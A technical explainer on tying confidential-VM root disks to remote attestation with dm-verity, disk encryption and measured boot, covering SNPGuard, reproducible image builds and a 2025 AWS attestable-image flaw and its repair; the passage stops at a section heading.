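# Binding the disks of confidential virtual machines to attestation with dm-verity and sealed encryption keys

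## What a launch measurement covers and why the disk is outside it

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates so that the host computer cannot read it. Cloud providers rent these machines to customers who want to use a provider's hardware without having to trust the provider. AMD sells the technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Both support remote attestation, in which the platform signs a report on what the VM contained when it started. Before sending any data, a customer can check this report to tell whether the VM started with the expected software or an altered copy.

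The central part of the attestation report is the launch measurement, a hash of the VM's initial memory and processor state. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes.) The initial memory usually holds only a few megabytes of firmware. The operating system, the program that serves an AI model and the model's weights are all on disks, which the measurement doesn't cover. Those disks belong to the host, meaning the machine, the operator and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) outside the confidential VM. Extending the report to cover the gigabytes on them requires extra mechanisms, most of them ordinary Linux disk software.

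### The attacker

The usual assumption is that the host is hostile and has full control of the disks. For example, *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), a storage system from the Technical University of Munich, assumes an attacker who can inspect, modify or replay anything outside the VM.

Such a host can access the disk at every stage. It holds the disk image before the VM first starts, because the customer had to upload it. While the VM runs, devices cannot write directly into protected memory, so every block crosses a shared, unencrypted buffer that the host can read and change. Between runs, the host can rewrite the disk, attach a different one, restore an older copy, or start two VMs from the same disk.

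*Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes online attacks, on a running system, from offline attacks, on a stopped one, and describes offline attacks as harder to detect. A running VM can keep check values in its protected memory and compare each disk block against them, but it loses that memory when it restarts. It then has only the disk and any information it can get from a trusted party elsewhere.

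The model does not cover the host destroying the disk or declining to start the VM, which none of the techniques here prevent. It also does not cover access patterns, since encryption does not hide which blocks the VM reads or when. Both papers also exclude side channels and physical attacks on the memory. Excluding physical attacks is a real restriction, because *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024), which presents an open-source attestation tool for AMD's SEV-SNP, describes SEV-SNP as a defence against attackers with physical access to the machine.

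### What the report contains

On SEV-SNP a coprocessor on the chip builds the measurement while the host loads the VM. The host hands over the initial memory, and for each 4 KB page the coprocessor's firmware updates a running digest D, which starts at zero. In simplified form, the rule in AMD's firmware specification is:

D_new = SHA-384(D_old ‖ SHA-384(page contents) ‖ page type, permissions, address)

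Here ‖ means joining the data end to end, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. Because each digest goes into the next, the final value depends on the contents, position and order of all the measured pages. The firmware also measures each virtual processor's saved register state this way, so a VM with eight virtual processors has a different measurement from the same VM with four. For a few pages, including the page of secret keys that the firmware fills in, the firmware includes the type and address but uses zeros in place of the contents hash.

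The report contains the 48-byte measurement, 32 bytes that the host supplied at launch, 64 bytes that the VM chooses, some version and policy fields, and the signature. The customer sends a random number for the VM to include in its 64 bytes, so that the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one. The VM can also include a public key or its hash, so that the customer can encrypt a secret that only this VM can open.

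SEV-SNP has a single measurement, and nothing can add to it once the VM is running. TDX has an equivalent, MRTD, which Intel (2025) defines as a SHA-384 digest of the build process that the platform completes before the VM runs. Next to it TDX provides four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. These start at zero, and software inside the VM can extend them but cannot set them:

RTMR[i] ← SHA-384(RTMR[i] ‖ x)

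Typically x is the hash of something the VM is about to load. A malicious program can add entries after it starts, but it cannot remove the entry that an earlier stage made for it. If a bootloader loads a program without measuring it, however, the registers contain no record of that program. The chain of measurements therefore has to begin in firmware that MRTD already covers.

Intel is explicit that the initial pages typically contain virtual BIOS code and that most of a VM's code and data arrive later. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* gives one provider's allocation:

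- MRTD covers the firmware.
- RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration.
- RTMR1 covers the bootloader.
- RTMR2 covers the kernel and its command line, the text of options that the kernel receives at start.
- RTMR3 is free for the customer's own software.

Since version 6.16 the Linux kernel has exposed all four as files that programs in the VM can read and extend, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

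Many confidential VMs also have a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of the security chip that records measurements and guards keys. A typical TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), which follow the same extend rule. Under the conventions in the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, PCRs 0 to 7 are reserved for firmware and the operating system can use 8 to 15. On SEV-SNP, a virtual TPM therefore supplies the runtime registers that the hardware lacks. How far these registers can be trusted depends on who runs the TPM. Google Cloud describes its own TPM values as software-attested, in contrast to the hardware-attested registers, and a host that ran the TPM program could in principle make up the values. SEV-SNP can avoid this problem because it has privilege levels within the VM. As Wilke and Scopelliti note, a virtual TPM can run inside the protected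 memory at a higher privilege level than the guest operating system.

These values can cover the kernel, its command line and the initramfs (the small filesystem that loads into memory with the kernel, then finds and mounts the real root disk) in one of two ways. On SEV-SNP, QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* documentation describes a table of three hashes, one for each component, which QEMU, the program that runs the VM on the host, prepares before launch. QEMU copies the table into a page that the firmware sets aside for it, so the launch measurement covers the hashes. The VM's firmware then hashes the components it has received and refuses to boot if they differ from the table. The untrusted host can safely write the table because a false hash changes the measurement, and a true hash with the wrong kernel stops the boot. On TDX, or with a TPM on any platform, each boot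 stage instead extends a register with the hash of the next stage before handing over control. On Google's machines, the kernel command line goes into PCR 8 and the files that the bootloader reads go into PCR 9. Some systems pack the kernel, initramfs and command line into one file, a unified kernel image (UKI). systemd, the software that manages startup on most Linux systems, includes an experimental tool that calculates the PCR 11 value such a file should produce. A verifier needs an expected value like this to compare with the measurement.

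### Why the disk stays outside

Neither route measures the root disk. The launch measurement covers memory that the host fills before the VM starts, and the VM reads its disk afterwards, block by block, as programs need the data. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) divide attestation into four levels, from the chip through the firmware and the kernel to services and applications. They observe that the most basic deployed attestations concentrate on the chip and the firmware. Most of what a customer cares about is at the application level and is stored on the disk.

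The initramfs could measure a disk small enough to fit in memory by reading the whole disk at startup, hashing it and extending a register with the result. Model weights, however, range from gigabytes to terabytes, according to Sommer and colleagues, who measured the common hash function SHA-256 at about 1 GB per second inside a confidential VM. At that rate, hashing a terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes before the VM could answer its first request.

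Spreading the work over many processor cores would shorten the wait, but the more serious problem is that the host can supply correct blocks during the hashing pass and different ones afterwards. The VM will have to read blocks again later unless it keeps the entire disk in protected memory. For a large disk, the VM therefore has to check each block as it reads it.

Hardware does not solve this problem either. The base TDX architecture has no trusted path to devices, and Intel leaves it to the guest's software to protect device data with cryptography. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a VM attest a device and encrypt the link to it. Sommer and colleagues note that few products support TDISP yet, and that it protects data on the way to the drive but not data stored on it.

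### Two remedies and the Linux layers behind them

One remedy is to fix the disk's contents with a hash. The image's builder computes, in advance, a single hash that depends on every byte of the image and puts it on the measured command line. A verifier who finds the expected measurement in the report knows what the disk must contain. The image cannot hold secrets, because the host can read it, and it cannot change without changing the measurement.

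The other remedy is for the owner to encrypt the disk before uploading it and send the key only to a VM whose attestation report is correct. The VM boots as far as the initramfs, then waits for the key while the owner checks the report.

With a measured dm-verity hash, anyone who checks the attestation report can tell which bytes the VM can read from its disk. Releasing an encryption key confirms to its owner that approved boot code received it, but not what someone with that key wrote to the disk. So a user of an AI service who wants to know which model is answering, but does not hold the key, learns nothing about the weights from the fact that the operator's disk unlocked.

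Linux supplies three layers for the purpose, each sitting between the filesystem and the raw disk.

dm-verity checks each block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes as the VM reads it, and the read fails if the block does not match. Everything rests on the root hash at the top of the tree, for which the VM needs a trustworthy source, and the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives a verified kernel command line as one way to supply the settings.

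dm-crypt encrypts data on its way to a writable disk and decrypts it on the way back, while LUKS2 is the on-disk header format that stores the cipher settings and the wrapped (that is, encrypted) disk key. The usual cipher mode, AES-XTS, hides the data but adds no check value, so a VM that reads a sector the host has altered gets garbage rather than an error.

dm-integrity stores a check value for each sector of a writable disk, and an attacker cannot forge these values if they depend on a secret key. dm-crypt can use it to get authenticated encryption, although an old sector still passes if the host restores its old check value too.

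Sommer and colleagues found dm-verity slower than dm-crypt combined with dm-integrity, at least on their machine, although Wilke and Scopelliti thought it might be faster. Inside a confidential VM, an unprotected disk delivered 6.56 GB per second, LUKS encryption 4.10, LUKS with SHA-256 authentication 4.11, and dm-verity 2.53. Adding authentication did not slow LUKS, but it raised processor use from 46% to 68%. At these rates, 100 GB of weights would take about 40 seconds to load through dm-verity, against 15 seconds with no protection. That delay seems tolerable for a server that loads its model once and then runs for days.

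In their talk *Full disk encryption for Confidential Computing guests*, Red Hat engineers Esposito and Kuznetsov (2026) described integrity protection for the LUKS volumes that systemd creates as experimental and still to come in systemd 260. Without it, an encrypted disk lacks authenticity, the assurance that the data comes from someone entitled to write it. Sommer and colleagues say that kernel disk encryption provides both secrecy and integrity, but this is true only of the authenticated mode.

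Freshness means that the VM gets the current disk contents rather than older ones that were once valid. dm-verity alone does not provide it, because the host can boot an old image with the command line that matches it. The only defence is for the verifier to stop accepting the old measurement.

| Layer | Secrecy | Authenticity | Freshness | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dm-verity | No | Yes, given a trusted root hash | Yes, if the verifier accepts only the current root hash | No |
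| dm-crypt with LUKS2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| dm-integrity with a secret key | No | Yes, for each sector | No | Yes |
| dm-crypt with LUKS2 and dm-integrity | Yes | Yes, for each sector | No | Yes |

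## SNPGuard: a read-only root filesystem fixed by the launch measurement

SNPGuard uses dm-verity so that the launch measurement covers an ordinary Linux root disk. Wilke and Scopelliti wrote it because there were few tools and little documentation for combining the existing open-source components. They intend it for experimenting with confidential VMs, not for production, though later production systems follow nearly the same steps.

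In its integrity-only workflow the VM boots without waiting for anyone, and the owner can attest it at any later time. The cost is that the host can read everything in the image. (A second workflow encrypts the root disk and pauses the boot until the owner sends the key.)

### Building the hash tree

The owner starts from an ordinary Debian or Ubuntu installation, preferably on a machine they trust. A script copies the root filesystem into a new image and deletes the SSH server's private keys, because the host could otherwise read them. It then computes the hash tree, which goes on a second disk.

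The Linux kernel documentation leaves the block size and hash function open. With the common choice of 4,096-byte blocks and SHA-256, the construction goes like this:

1. Split the disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes and compute h(block) = SHA-256(salt ‖ block) for each one. The salt is a value that the builder picks once per image, usually at random. It is not secret, and its effect is that identical blocks in two images get different hashes.
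2. Pack the resulting hashes, 32 bytes each, in order into new 4,096-byte blocks called hash blocks. Each has room for 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes, and zeros fill any space left in the last one.
3. Apply h to every hash block and pack the results into further hash blocks. Repeat until only one hash block remains.
4. Apply h to that block. The result is the root hash.

The documentation's example is a disk of 32,768 data blocks, or 128 MiB. The lowest level of its tree needs 32,768 / 128 = 256 hash blocks, the middle level needs 256 / 128 = 2, and the top level is a single block that holds two hashes. The tree takes up 259 blocks in total, about 0.8% of the data's size. That proportion hardly changes with size, so 100 GB of model weights would need about 0.8 GB of hashes. The depth also grows slowly, since three levels are enough for 8 GiB and four for 1 TiB.

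Suppose a program in the VM reads data block 20,000 of the example disk, counting from zero. Four equations must hold:

- h(data block 20,000) equals entry 32 of lowest-level hash block 156, since 20,000 = 156 × 128 + 32.
- h(lowest-level hash block 156) equals entry 28 of middle-level hash block 1, since 156 = 1 × 128 + 28.
- h(middle-level hash block 1) equals entry 1 of the top block.
- h(top block) equals the root hash.

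The hash blocks come from the host's disk, like the data, so a match at a lower level proves nothing until the last equation links the whole path to the root hash. If any of the four equations fails, the read fails. With no hash blocks cached, reading 4 KB requires hashing 16 KB. But the kernel keeps verified hash blocks in memory, and each lowest-level hash block covers 128 neighbouring data blocks, so a long sequential read needs little more than one hash per data block.

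The root hash does not fix dm-verity's settings, such as the number of data blocks. A header on the hash disk usually stores them, and the kernel leaves other software to verify that header. Because dm-verity hashes data blocks and hash blocks in the same way, a header that understated the number of data blocks could in principle make dm-verity accept hash blocks as data. The risk seems small, since the VM would find meaningless bytes where it expected a filesystem. A builder can remove the risk by putting the settings on the measured command line as well.

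### Putting the root hash under the measurement

The owner adds the root hash to the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers through QEMU's table of three hashes. This arrangement dates from 2021, when two IBM engineers, Murik and Franke, described a gap in an earlier generation of SEV in *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*. The processor measured the firmware, an open-source program called OVMF, but not the kernel that OVMF loaded. A host could load a malicious kernel with the approved firmware and still obtain the expected measurement. To do this once the hashes are in measured memory, the host would need firmware that skips the hash comparison, and that firmware would change the measurement.

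The arrangement works only if OVMF stops the boot every time the comparison fails. In *OvmfPkg*, Murik (2021) made the firmware refuse to load a kernel when a hash was missing or wrong. However, a host could still make the loading step itself fail, and the firmware could then move on to its next boot option. A patch from April 2024, which the Yocto Project (a toolkit for building custom Linux systems) has adopted, makes the firmware halt instead. An owner should therefore compute the expected measurement from a version of OVMF that includes this patch, since a match with older firmware would only confirm that the flaw is present.

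After the kernel starts, a script in the initramfs takes the root hash from the command line, opens the two disks through dm-verity and mounts the result read-only. Programs need to write to a few directories, so the script copies those into protected memory. It then generates new SSH keys, requests an attestation report and hands control to the system on the root disk. The same kernel keeps running, so a newer kernel installed inside the image has no effect. To change kernels, the owner has to launch the VM with a different one, which changes the measurement.

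### Checking the report

The script puts a fingerprint of the VM's new public SSH key into the 64 bytes of the report that the VM can choose. The owner fetches the report over SSH. Wilke and Scopelliti's tool then checks AMD's signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and the fingerprint with the key that the SSH connection used. If all three checks pass, the machine at the other end of the connection is the VM that the report describes.

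In this report, the SSH key replaces the random number from the owner that usually protects against reuse of an old report. An old report contains the fingerprint of an old key, and the private half of that key was only ever in the memory of the VM that generated it.

Computing the expected launch measurement takes no special hardware, only copies of the firmware, kernel and initramfs, the exact command line, and the number and model of the virtual processors. Kulke (2024), in *Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers*, a post for the Confidential Containers project, does it with a single command. SNPGuard keeps these settings in one file that both the launch script and the checking tool read, which avoids the common mistake of launching with one configuration and checking against another. The file also records the oldest acceptable version of the processor's firmware and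 whether debugging is on, which have separate fields in the attestation report.

A matching measurement confirms that the VM started with the expected configuration, but that configuration may still be insecure. SNPGuard's default command line sends the VM's console to the host so that people trying the tool can watch it boot. Wilke and Scopelliti warn users to remove that option on a remote machine, because console data passes through unencrypted memory.

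### From a valid report to the bytes on the disk

The argument that a valid report fixes the contents of the root disk has five steps, each with its own assumption:

1. The signature is valid, so a genuine AMD processor measured this VM. This assumes that AMD's signing keys are safe and that the processor and its firmware have no exploitable flaw.
2. The measurement equals the expected value, so the VM started with the expected firmware and the expected table of hashes. This assumes that SHA-384 is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash.
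3. The expected firmware ran, so the kernel, initramfs and command line are the ones in the table. This assumes that the firmware halts on every failure and that SHA-256 is collision-resistant.
4. The expected initramfs read the expected root hash, so it mounted a disk under that root hash. This assumes that the initramfs refuses any other root: it has no fallback to an unverified disk and no rescue shell that the host can reach.
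5. dm-verity checks every read against the root hash, so programs receive only the builder's data. This again assumes collision resistance, and also that the kernel checks a copy which the host can no longer change.

Step 5 relies on the collision resistance of SHA-256. If the VM accepted a false data block, the path from that block up to the root hash would differ from the honest path at the bottom and agree with it at the top, so at some level two different blocks would have the same hash. There is no known practical way to produce such a collision. A host that attacks somebody else's image has an even harder task, since it must match hashes it did not choose. Collisions would mainly help an attacker who had contributed to the image, for instance by supplying a package.

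The scheme assumes that the kernel copies each block out of the buffer shared with the host before hashing it. Otherwise, the host could change the contents between the hash and the copy. Linux copies the block into protected memory first, and dm-verity, which sits above the disk driver, hashes that private copy.

Step 4 looks the weakest, because it depends on somebody having read the initramfs code carefully. SNPGuard makes this fairly easy by using a small shell script. A general-purpose initramfs, which supports many kinds of disk and many recovery options, would take much more work to review.

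The report guarantees only that the VM will detect an altered block when it reads that block. It doesn't show that the disk is intact, because the host may have altered any number of blocks before or after the VM produced the report.

### What happens when a block does not match

By default, when dm-verity detects a violation, it only fails the read, and the program that asked for the data gets an input/output error. The kernel documentation describes this behaviour, as does Broz in *Support activation options for error handling modes in dm-verity*, the change that gave the standard setup tool options for other responses. Wilke and Scopelliti, and also Kulke, write instead that a violation leads to a kernel panic, which stops the whole machine.

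Kulke's demonstration also produced an error and no panic. Kulke built a 100 MB image, changed one letter in one file and opened the image through dm-verity with the original root hash. The image mounted normally, but reading the altered file failed with an input/output error, and the kernel log gave the number of the corrupted block. A bad block can still cause a panic indirectly, for example if it belongs to a program the system needs, but an owner who wants a panic every time has to configure it explicitly.

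| dm-verity option | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | A read that fails its check returns an error, and the VM keeps running |
| restart_on_corruption | The VM restarts |
| panic_on_corruption | The kernel panics |
| ignore_corruption | The kernel logs the mismatch and passes on the false data |
| check_at_most_once | The kernel checks each data block only the first time it reads it from the disk |

The default protects integrity because no false data reaches a program, but it lets the host choose which reads fail. A program might treat an unreadable settings file as missing and continue with unsafe defaults. A panic prevents this but lets the host crash the VM, which the host could switch off anyway. Restarting is less attractive because the same bad block may still be there after the restart, and according to the documentation, other software has to prevent an endless loop.

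Even panic_on_corruption applies only when a hash does not match, and a hostile host can also cause read errors whenever it likes. According to a change note in the Linux kernel documentation, Maxim Suhanov reported that dm-verity did not crash on such errors and that an attacker could in theory exploit this. The developers first extended the existing restart and panic options to cover read errors. In October 2024 they reversed that change and added two separate options, restart_on_error and panic_on_error (Torvalds, 2024, *Merge tag 'for-6.12/dm-fixes'*). A confidential VM that should stop at any interference with its disk therefore needs both panic_on_corruption and panic_on_error.

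The last two options in the table are dangerous here. With ignore_corruption, the hash tree no longer protects anything. With check_at_most_once, which is meant for devices short of memory or processing power, dm-verity detects only changes made before a block is first read. The host can swap the block after that, just as it could after a single hashing pass at startup.

The measurement must cover these options for the same reason it must cover the root hash. Many Linux systems let systemd set up dm-verity from the kernel command line, where it accepts both ignore-corruption and check-at-most-once. The switch systemd.verity=no, also set on the command line, disables systemd's dm-verity setup completely. A verifier who checked only for the right root hash could miss an option that made the hash useless. SNPGuard's measurement covers the full command line, so adding any option changes the measurement.

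### Why a verifier needs a reproducible build

The expected measurement is a 48-byte number, so someone who did not build the image, such as a user of an AI service, cannot tell from it what software the image contains. The operator can publish source code and claim that it produces this measurement, but the user can check this only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source produces exactly the same bits on any machine. The user or an auditor can then run the build, compute the measurement and compare it with the expected one.

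A rebuilt image must be identical to the original to produce the same measurement. If one file's timestamp differs, the block that stores it changes, and so do the root hash, the command line and the measurement. A reproducible build therefore has to fix the timestamps and the order of files, as well as the filesystem's identifiers and the dm-verity salt, which tools otherwise choose at random.

Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has tried two ways of doing this. It began with Yocto, which compiles the whole operating system from source. The images were identical, but Flashbots' *Beyond Yocto* reports that users needed hours of build time and hundreds of gigabytes of disk space to check one. Flashbots proposed switching to mkosi, a systemd tool that assembles images from a distribution's ready-made packages. This is much faster, but users have to trust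 that Debian's packages match their published source.

Debian's volunteers report that 97% of packages build reproducibly in a test environment, and that for 95% an independent rebuild gives the exact file in Debian's archive. All the packages that Flashbots needed had passed these tests. A user can rely on the tests or repeat them for the packages that matter most. The time needed to build from source also depends on the image. A developer of dstack, another confidential VM system, replied that a full Yocto build of dstack takes about 30 minutes.

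Reproducibility connects a measurement to source code, but somebody still has to read the code. It also doesn't cover components that the user cannot rebuild. In *Building Secure Ethereum Blocks on Minimal Intel TDX Confidential VMs*, Flashbots lists Microsoft's Azure cloud among the parties that its users must trust, because Azure's firmware is proprietary.

Kulke ran into the same limit when booting one image locally and on Azure. Only four of the 12 TPM registers Kulke compared had the same value in both places. One of the four was PCR 11, which covers the kernel, initramfs and command line, and therefore the root hash. A verifier can check the operating system this way, but has to trust Azure for the firmware beneath it.

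### Putting everything in the initramfs

A simpler design has no root disk. The builder packs the whole operating system and its applications into the initramfs, which the measurement already covers, so dm-verity is unnecessary. The system runs from protected memory, so the host cannot alter its files or make reads fail after startup. Flashbots used this design for its Ethereum software.

The drawback is that an initramfs stays in memory for as long as the VM runs. Kulke points out that in the worst case it takes up about twice its size, because the VM also keeps the compressed original. A dm-verity disk uses memory only for the blocks in use. The dstack developer gave this as a reason for keeping a separate root disk, saying that holding hundreds of megabytes permanently in memory was unacceptable for a general-purpose image.

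Careful trimming narrows the difference. Poll reports in *Constellation 💖 mkosi* that moving to mkosi cut the image of Constellation, a system for running containers in confidential VMs, from 10 GB to 600 MB. If that smaller image were an initramfs, it might occupy up to 1.2 GB. This would be a poor use of a small VM's memory, but it hardly matters on a server with enough memory to run a large language model, where a simpler chain of trust could well be worth the extra memory. The model's weights, however, can be hundreds of times larger than the operating system, and holding a second copy of them in memory would be very wasteful. An AI service therefore probably needs dm-verity for its weights even if its operating system fits in the initramfs.

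### Tools and cloud support since 2024

When Wilke and Scopelliti published SNPGuard, it depended on AMD's modified versions of Linux, QEMU and OVMF. These changed often, and some versions altered the initial processor state, so the measurement no longer matched the expected value. SNPGuard therefore came with frozen copies. The standard version of QEMU has since gained measured kernel hashes for SEV-SNP, and AMD's repository now has a section on support in the standard releases, as well as scripts for building the development versions.

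The larger obstacle was that in 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not let customers supply their own firmware for a confidential VM, so the full workflow ran only on machines where the owner controlled the launch. Some smaller providers now offer that control. IONOS Cloud's *Deploy a Confidential VM with SNPGuard* tells customers to upload an image containing their own firmware, kernel, initramfs and kernel parameters, which IONOS uses to launch the VM. The image also contains a signed copy of the expected measurement, which the processor compares with the real one before the VM runs. The tool in this guide is a separate program with the same name as SNPGuard, and it encrypts the root disk. Since the customer controls the kernel command line, a dm-verity root hash should also work there. In June 2026 Onidel, another small provider, published a guide to checking the expected measurement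 (Aleksander, in *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*).

COCOON, a network that runs AI models on other people's servers, uses a similar design on Intel's TDX, as its *TDX and Guest Images* describes. Its initramfs takes the root hash from the command line and mounts a read-only disk through dm-verity, much as SNPGuard's does. TDX holds the measurements in MRTD and the runtime registers, and the root hash enters RTMR2 as part of the command line. COCOON builds its images reproducibly with mkosi and Debian.

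An owner can now get much of the same result on the large clouds without supplying firmware. Easy-TEE, a toolkit built on the same foundations as Flashbots' production systems, builds bit-identical images for Google Cloud, Azure and self-hosted TDX machines, and generates the values a verifier should expect.

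## Amazon's attestable images: a root hash that extra boot options could override

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also puts a dm-verity root hash on the kernel command line, but its design protects a VM from the customer's own administrators. Customers have to trust AWS, which runs the hardware, whereas SNPGuard treats the hardware operator as hostile. In December 2025, Amazon disclosed that those administrators could turn off verification of the root disk without changing the main register that identified the image.

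AWS made the feature, called EC2 instance attestation, generally available on 23 September 2025, including on machines with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). EC2 is AWS's service for renting VMs. Customers could already set up a VM that nobody could log in to, but they had no way to verify that a particular VM was set up that way.

### Keeping out the account's own administrators

AWS runs its VMs on hardware and software that it calls the Nitro System. According to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, no AWS employee or system can log in to a Nitro host or read a VM's memory. AWS suggests that customers with very sensitive data also shut out their own account administrators by removing every form of interactive access from the VM image.

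This matters most when the account belongs to someone other than the secret's owner. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of a talk by two AWS engineers, gives the example of a company that has spent heavily on training an AI model. A customer wants to use the model but won't send confidential prompts to the company's servers, so the company lets the model run in the customer's AWS account. The customer's administrators then control the VM that holds the weights and could copy them, so the company wants to release the weights only to a VM that runs the company's image and gives those administrators no access.

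### From the image to the key

AWS calls such an image an attestable Amazon Machine Image (AMI). AWS's *Attestable AMIs* and AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* describe how to make one, and the whole process goes roughly like this:

1. An open-source tool, KIWI NG, builds the image from a written description. The root filesystem uses EROFS, a read-only format, and dm-verity supplies its root hash.
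2. The tool packs the kernel, the initramfs and a command line containing the root hash into a UKI.
3. A second tool, nitro-tpm-pcr-compute, reads the UKI and calculates the PCR values that a VM should have after booting from it. The owner can do this before any VM exists.
4. The owner copies the values into the policy of an encryption key held by AWS's Key Management Service (KMS).
5. When a VM boots, its firmware hashes the UKI into PCR4 of NitroTPM, the virtual TPM that AWS provides. The initramfs then mounts the root disk through dm-verity.
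6. The VM asks for a signed attestation document, which lists its PCR values and includes a public key that the VM has chosen. It sends the document to KMS with a request to decrypt something.
7. KMS compares the PCR values with the policy. If they match, it encrypts its answer with the public key in the document.

The system keeps writes to the root filesystem in memory and loses them at restart. The VM therefore always restarts in the state that the owner measured and can obtain its keys again.

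In the demonstration that Kazuya transcribed, the secret is a copy of the language model Mistral 7B, about 4 GB. The owner encrypts the file with a data key, encrypts the data key with the KMS key, and publishes both ciphertexts. KMS therefore decrypts only the short data key, and the VM decrypts the model. The application also hashes the weights and extends PCR15 with the result, so a user who checks the attestation document can tell which model the VM loaded.

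That user also needs a reproducible build to find out what the image does with the prompts. The engineers packaged the same application with both KIWI NG and Nix, another build tool, and described reproducible builds as an advantage of Nix. Nix would therefore be the better choice for a company that wants its customers to check the image themselves.

### Amazon as the signer

The Nitro hypervisor signs the attestation document, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, and the signing certificates lead back to a root certificate that Amazon controls. On SEV-SNP and TDX, the signature comes from the processor's maker, so a customer doesn't have to trust the cloud provider for a VM's launch measurement. With Nitro, only Amazon vouches for the measurements, so if it were dishonest, it could sign a document with any PCR values it liked.

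The document also leaves out part of the boot. PCR0 and PCR1 normally record the firmware and its data, but AWS keeps both at constant values so that it can update its early boot code without breaking customers' policies. Customers therefore can't tell from these values which version of that code ran.

Amazon offers other reasons to trust it. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, which affirmed Amazon's claims about Nitro, and contract terms that restrict access by AWS staff. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to a VM's memory. Since 2026 Amazon has also had a machine-checked proof that this component keeps one VM's data isolated from everyone else. The proof covers the operations that start, run and stop a VM, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler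 are correct. At launch the component was available on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

This is strong evidence about the design, but it doesn't let a customer check from outside that a particular machine is running the proven code. Wilson writes in the slides that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". That seems acceptable for a company that already keeps its data at AWS and mainly fears its own administrators, or a customer's, but the design is no use to anyone who wants to avoid trusting Amazon.

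### The flaw: options from outside the measured file

On 5 December 2025 Amazon published an advisory about a flaw in the attestable images. *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, reproduces the advisory in full. The flaw is that the command line the kernel finally receives can differ from the one that PCR4 covers.

A UKI is a program that the firmware starts and can pass parameters to. The firmware takes these parameters from a boot variable, a stored setting that specifies what to start and how. On AWS, the boot variables are part of a block of firmware settings called UefiData, which an administrator with the right permissions can change.

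Whether the UKI uses the parameters depends on Secure Boot, a firmware feature that allows only boot programs signed with an approved key to run. A UKI that has its own command line ignores any other when Secure Boot is on, but accepts options from the boot variable when it is off. According to the advisory, an administrator could use this to pass an option that turned off integrity checking of the root filesystem. The UKI file was unchanged, so PCR4 still had its expected value.

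A KMS policy that checked only PCR4 would then release the key to a VM whose root disk nobody had verified. The measured file still contained the correct root hash, but that hash no longer determined which disk contents the VM would accept.

SNPGuard doesn't have this gap, because its launch measurement covers the command line that the kernel receives. In an attestable image, PCR4 covers only the command-line text that the builder embedded in the file.

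According to the advisory, the added options are appended to the embedded command line, but systemd's manual for the UKI's startup code says they override it. If the manual is right, the kernel can receive a command line without the root hash. The difference doesn't matter to a verifier, because in both cases PCR4 stays the same and the startup code records the added options in PCR12.

| Register | What it records | Would a key policy that checked it have caught the change? |
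|---|---|---|
| PCR4 | The boot programs, here the UKI with its embedded command line | No |
| PCR7 | The Secure Boot policy | Yes, if the expected value requires Secure Boot to be on |
| PCR12 | Any command line that the UKI received from outside | Yes, if the expected value is zero |

The condition on PCR7 is easy to overlook. Before the repair, nitro-tpm-pcr-compute gave owners values for PCR4 and PCR7 even when they were not using Secure Boot. That PCR7 value only confirmed that Secure Boot was off, which is the state in which the flaw exists, so copying both values into a policy might have given an owner false confidence. PCR1 could not have helped either, because AWS holds it constant, whereas ordinary PC firmware records its boot variables there.

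The advisory rates the flaw 6.0 out of 10, or medium, partly because the attacker needs high privileges in the account. If ordinary privileges were enough, the same formula would give 7.1, or high. The lower score is hard to justify for this product, because an attestable image has to keep out privileged administrators, and an owner who relied on PCR4 alone had no protection from them.

### The repair and the workarounds

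Version 1.1.0 of nitro-tpm-pcr-compute adds PCR12 to its output, with an expected value of zero. Lib.rs' *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute* (2025), a page in a catalogue of Rust software, dates this version to 1 December, four days before the advisory.

Zero works as an expected value for PCR12 because, once the register has been extended, returning it to zero would require an input whose SHA-384 hash is all zeros, and nobody knows how to find one. A zero PCR12 in the attestation document therefore means that the UKI recorded no command line from outside.

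The fix does not change the boot process. When Secure Boot is off, an administrator can still add boot options and the VM will still start, but KMS will not release the key if the policy checks PCR12. NitroTPM already recorded such changes, but owners had no reference value to compare them with. Installing the new tool therefore does not protect an existing key against added boot options until its owner also updates the policy.

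The advisory gave two workarounds for owners who could not upgrade immediately. They could add the zero value for PCR12 to the policy by hand, which has the same effect as the repair, or they could turn on Secure Boot and check PCR7. If an administrator then turned Secure Boot off or approved another signing key, PCR7 would change and KMS would withhold the key.

AWS now recommends PCR4 together with PCR12 for a standard boot, or PCR7 for Secure Boot. A policy based on PCR4 and PCR12 accepts only one exact image, so the owner has to change the policy with every release. A policy based on PCR7 accepts any image signed with the owner's certificate, which makes updates easier but also lets in old images with known flaws. AWS says that to exclude those, the owner has to issue a new certificate and update the policy and the images to match.

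The sample policy in AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* still checks only PCR4. The page only explains how to write such a condition, but an owner who copied the example for an image without Secure Boot would have the problem the advisory describes.

### Every route to the command line

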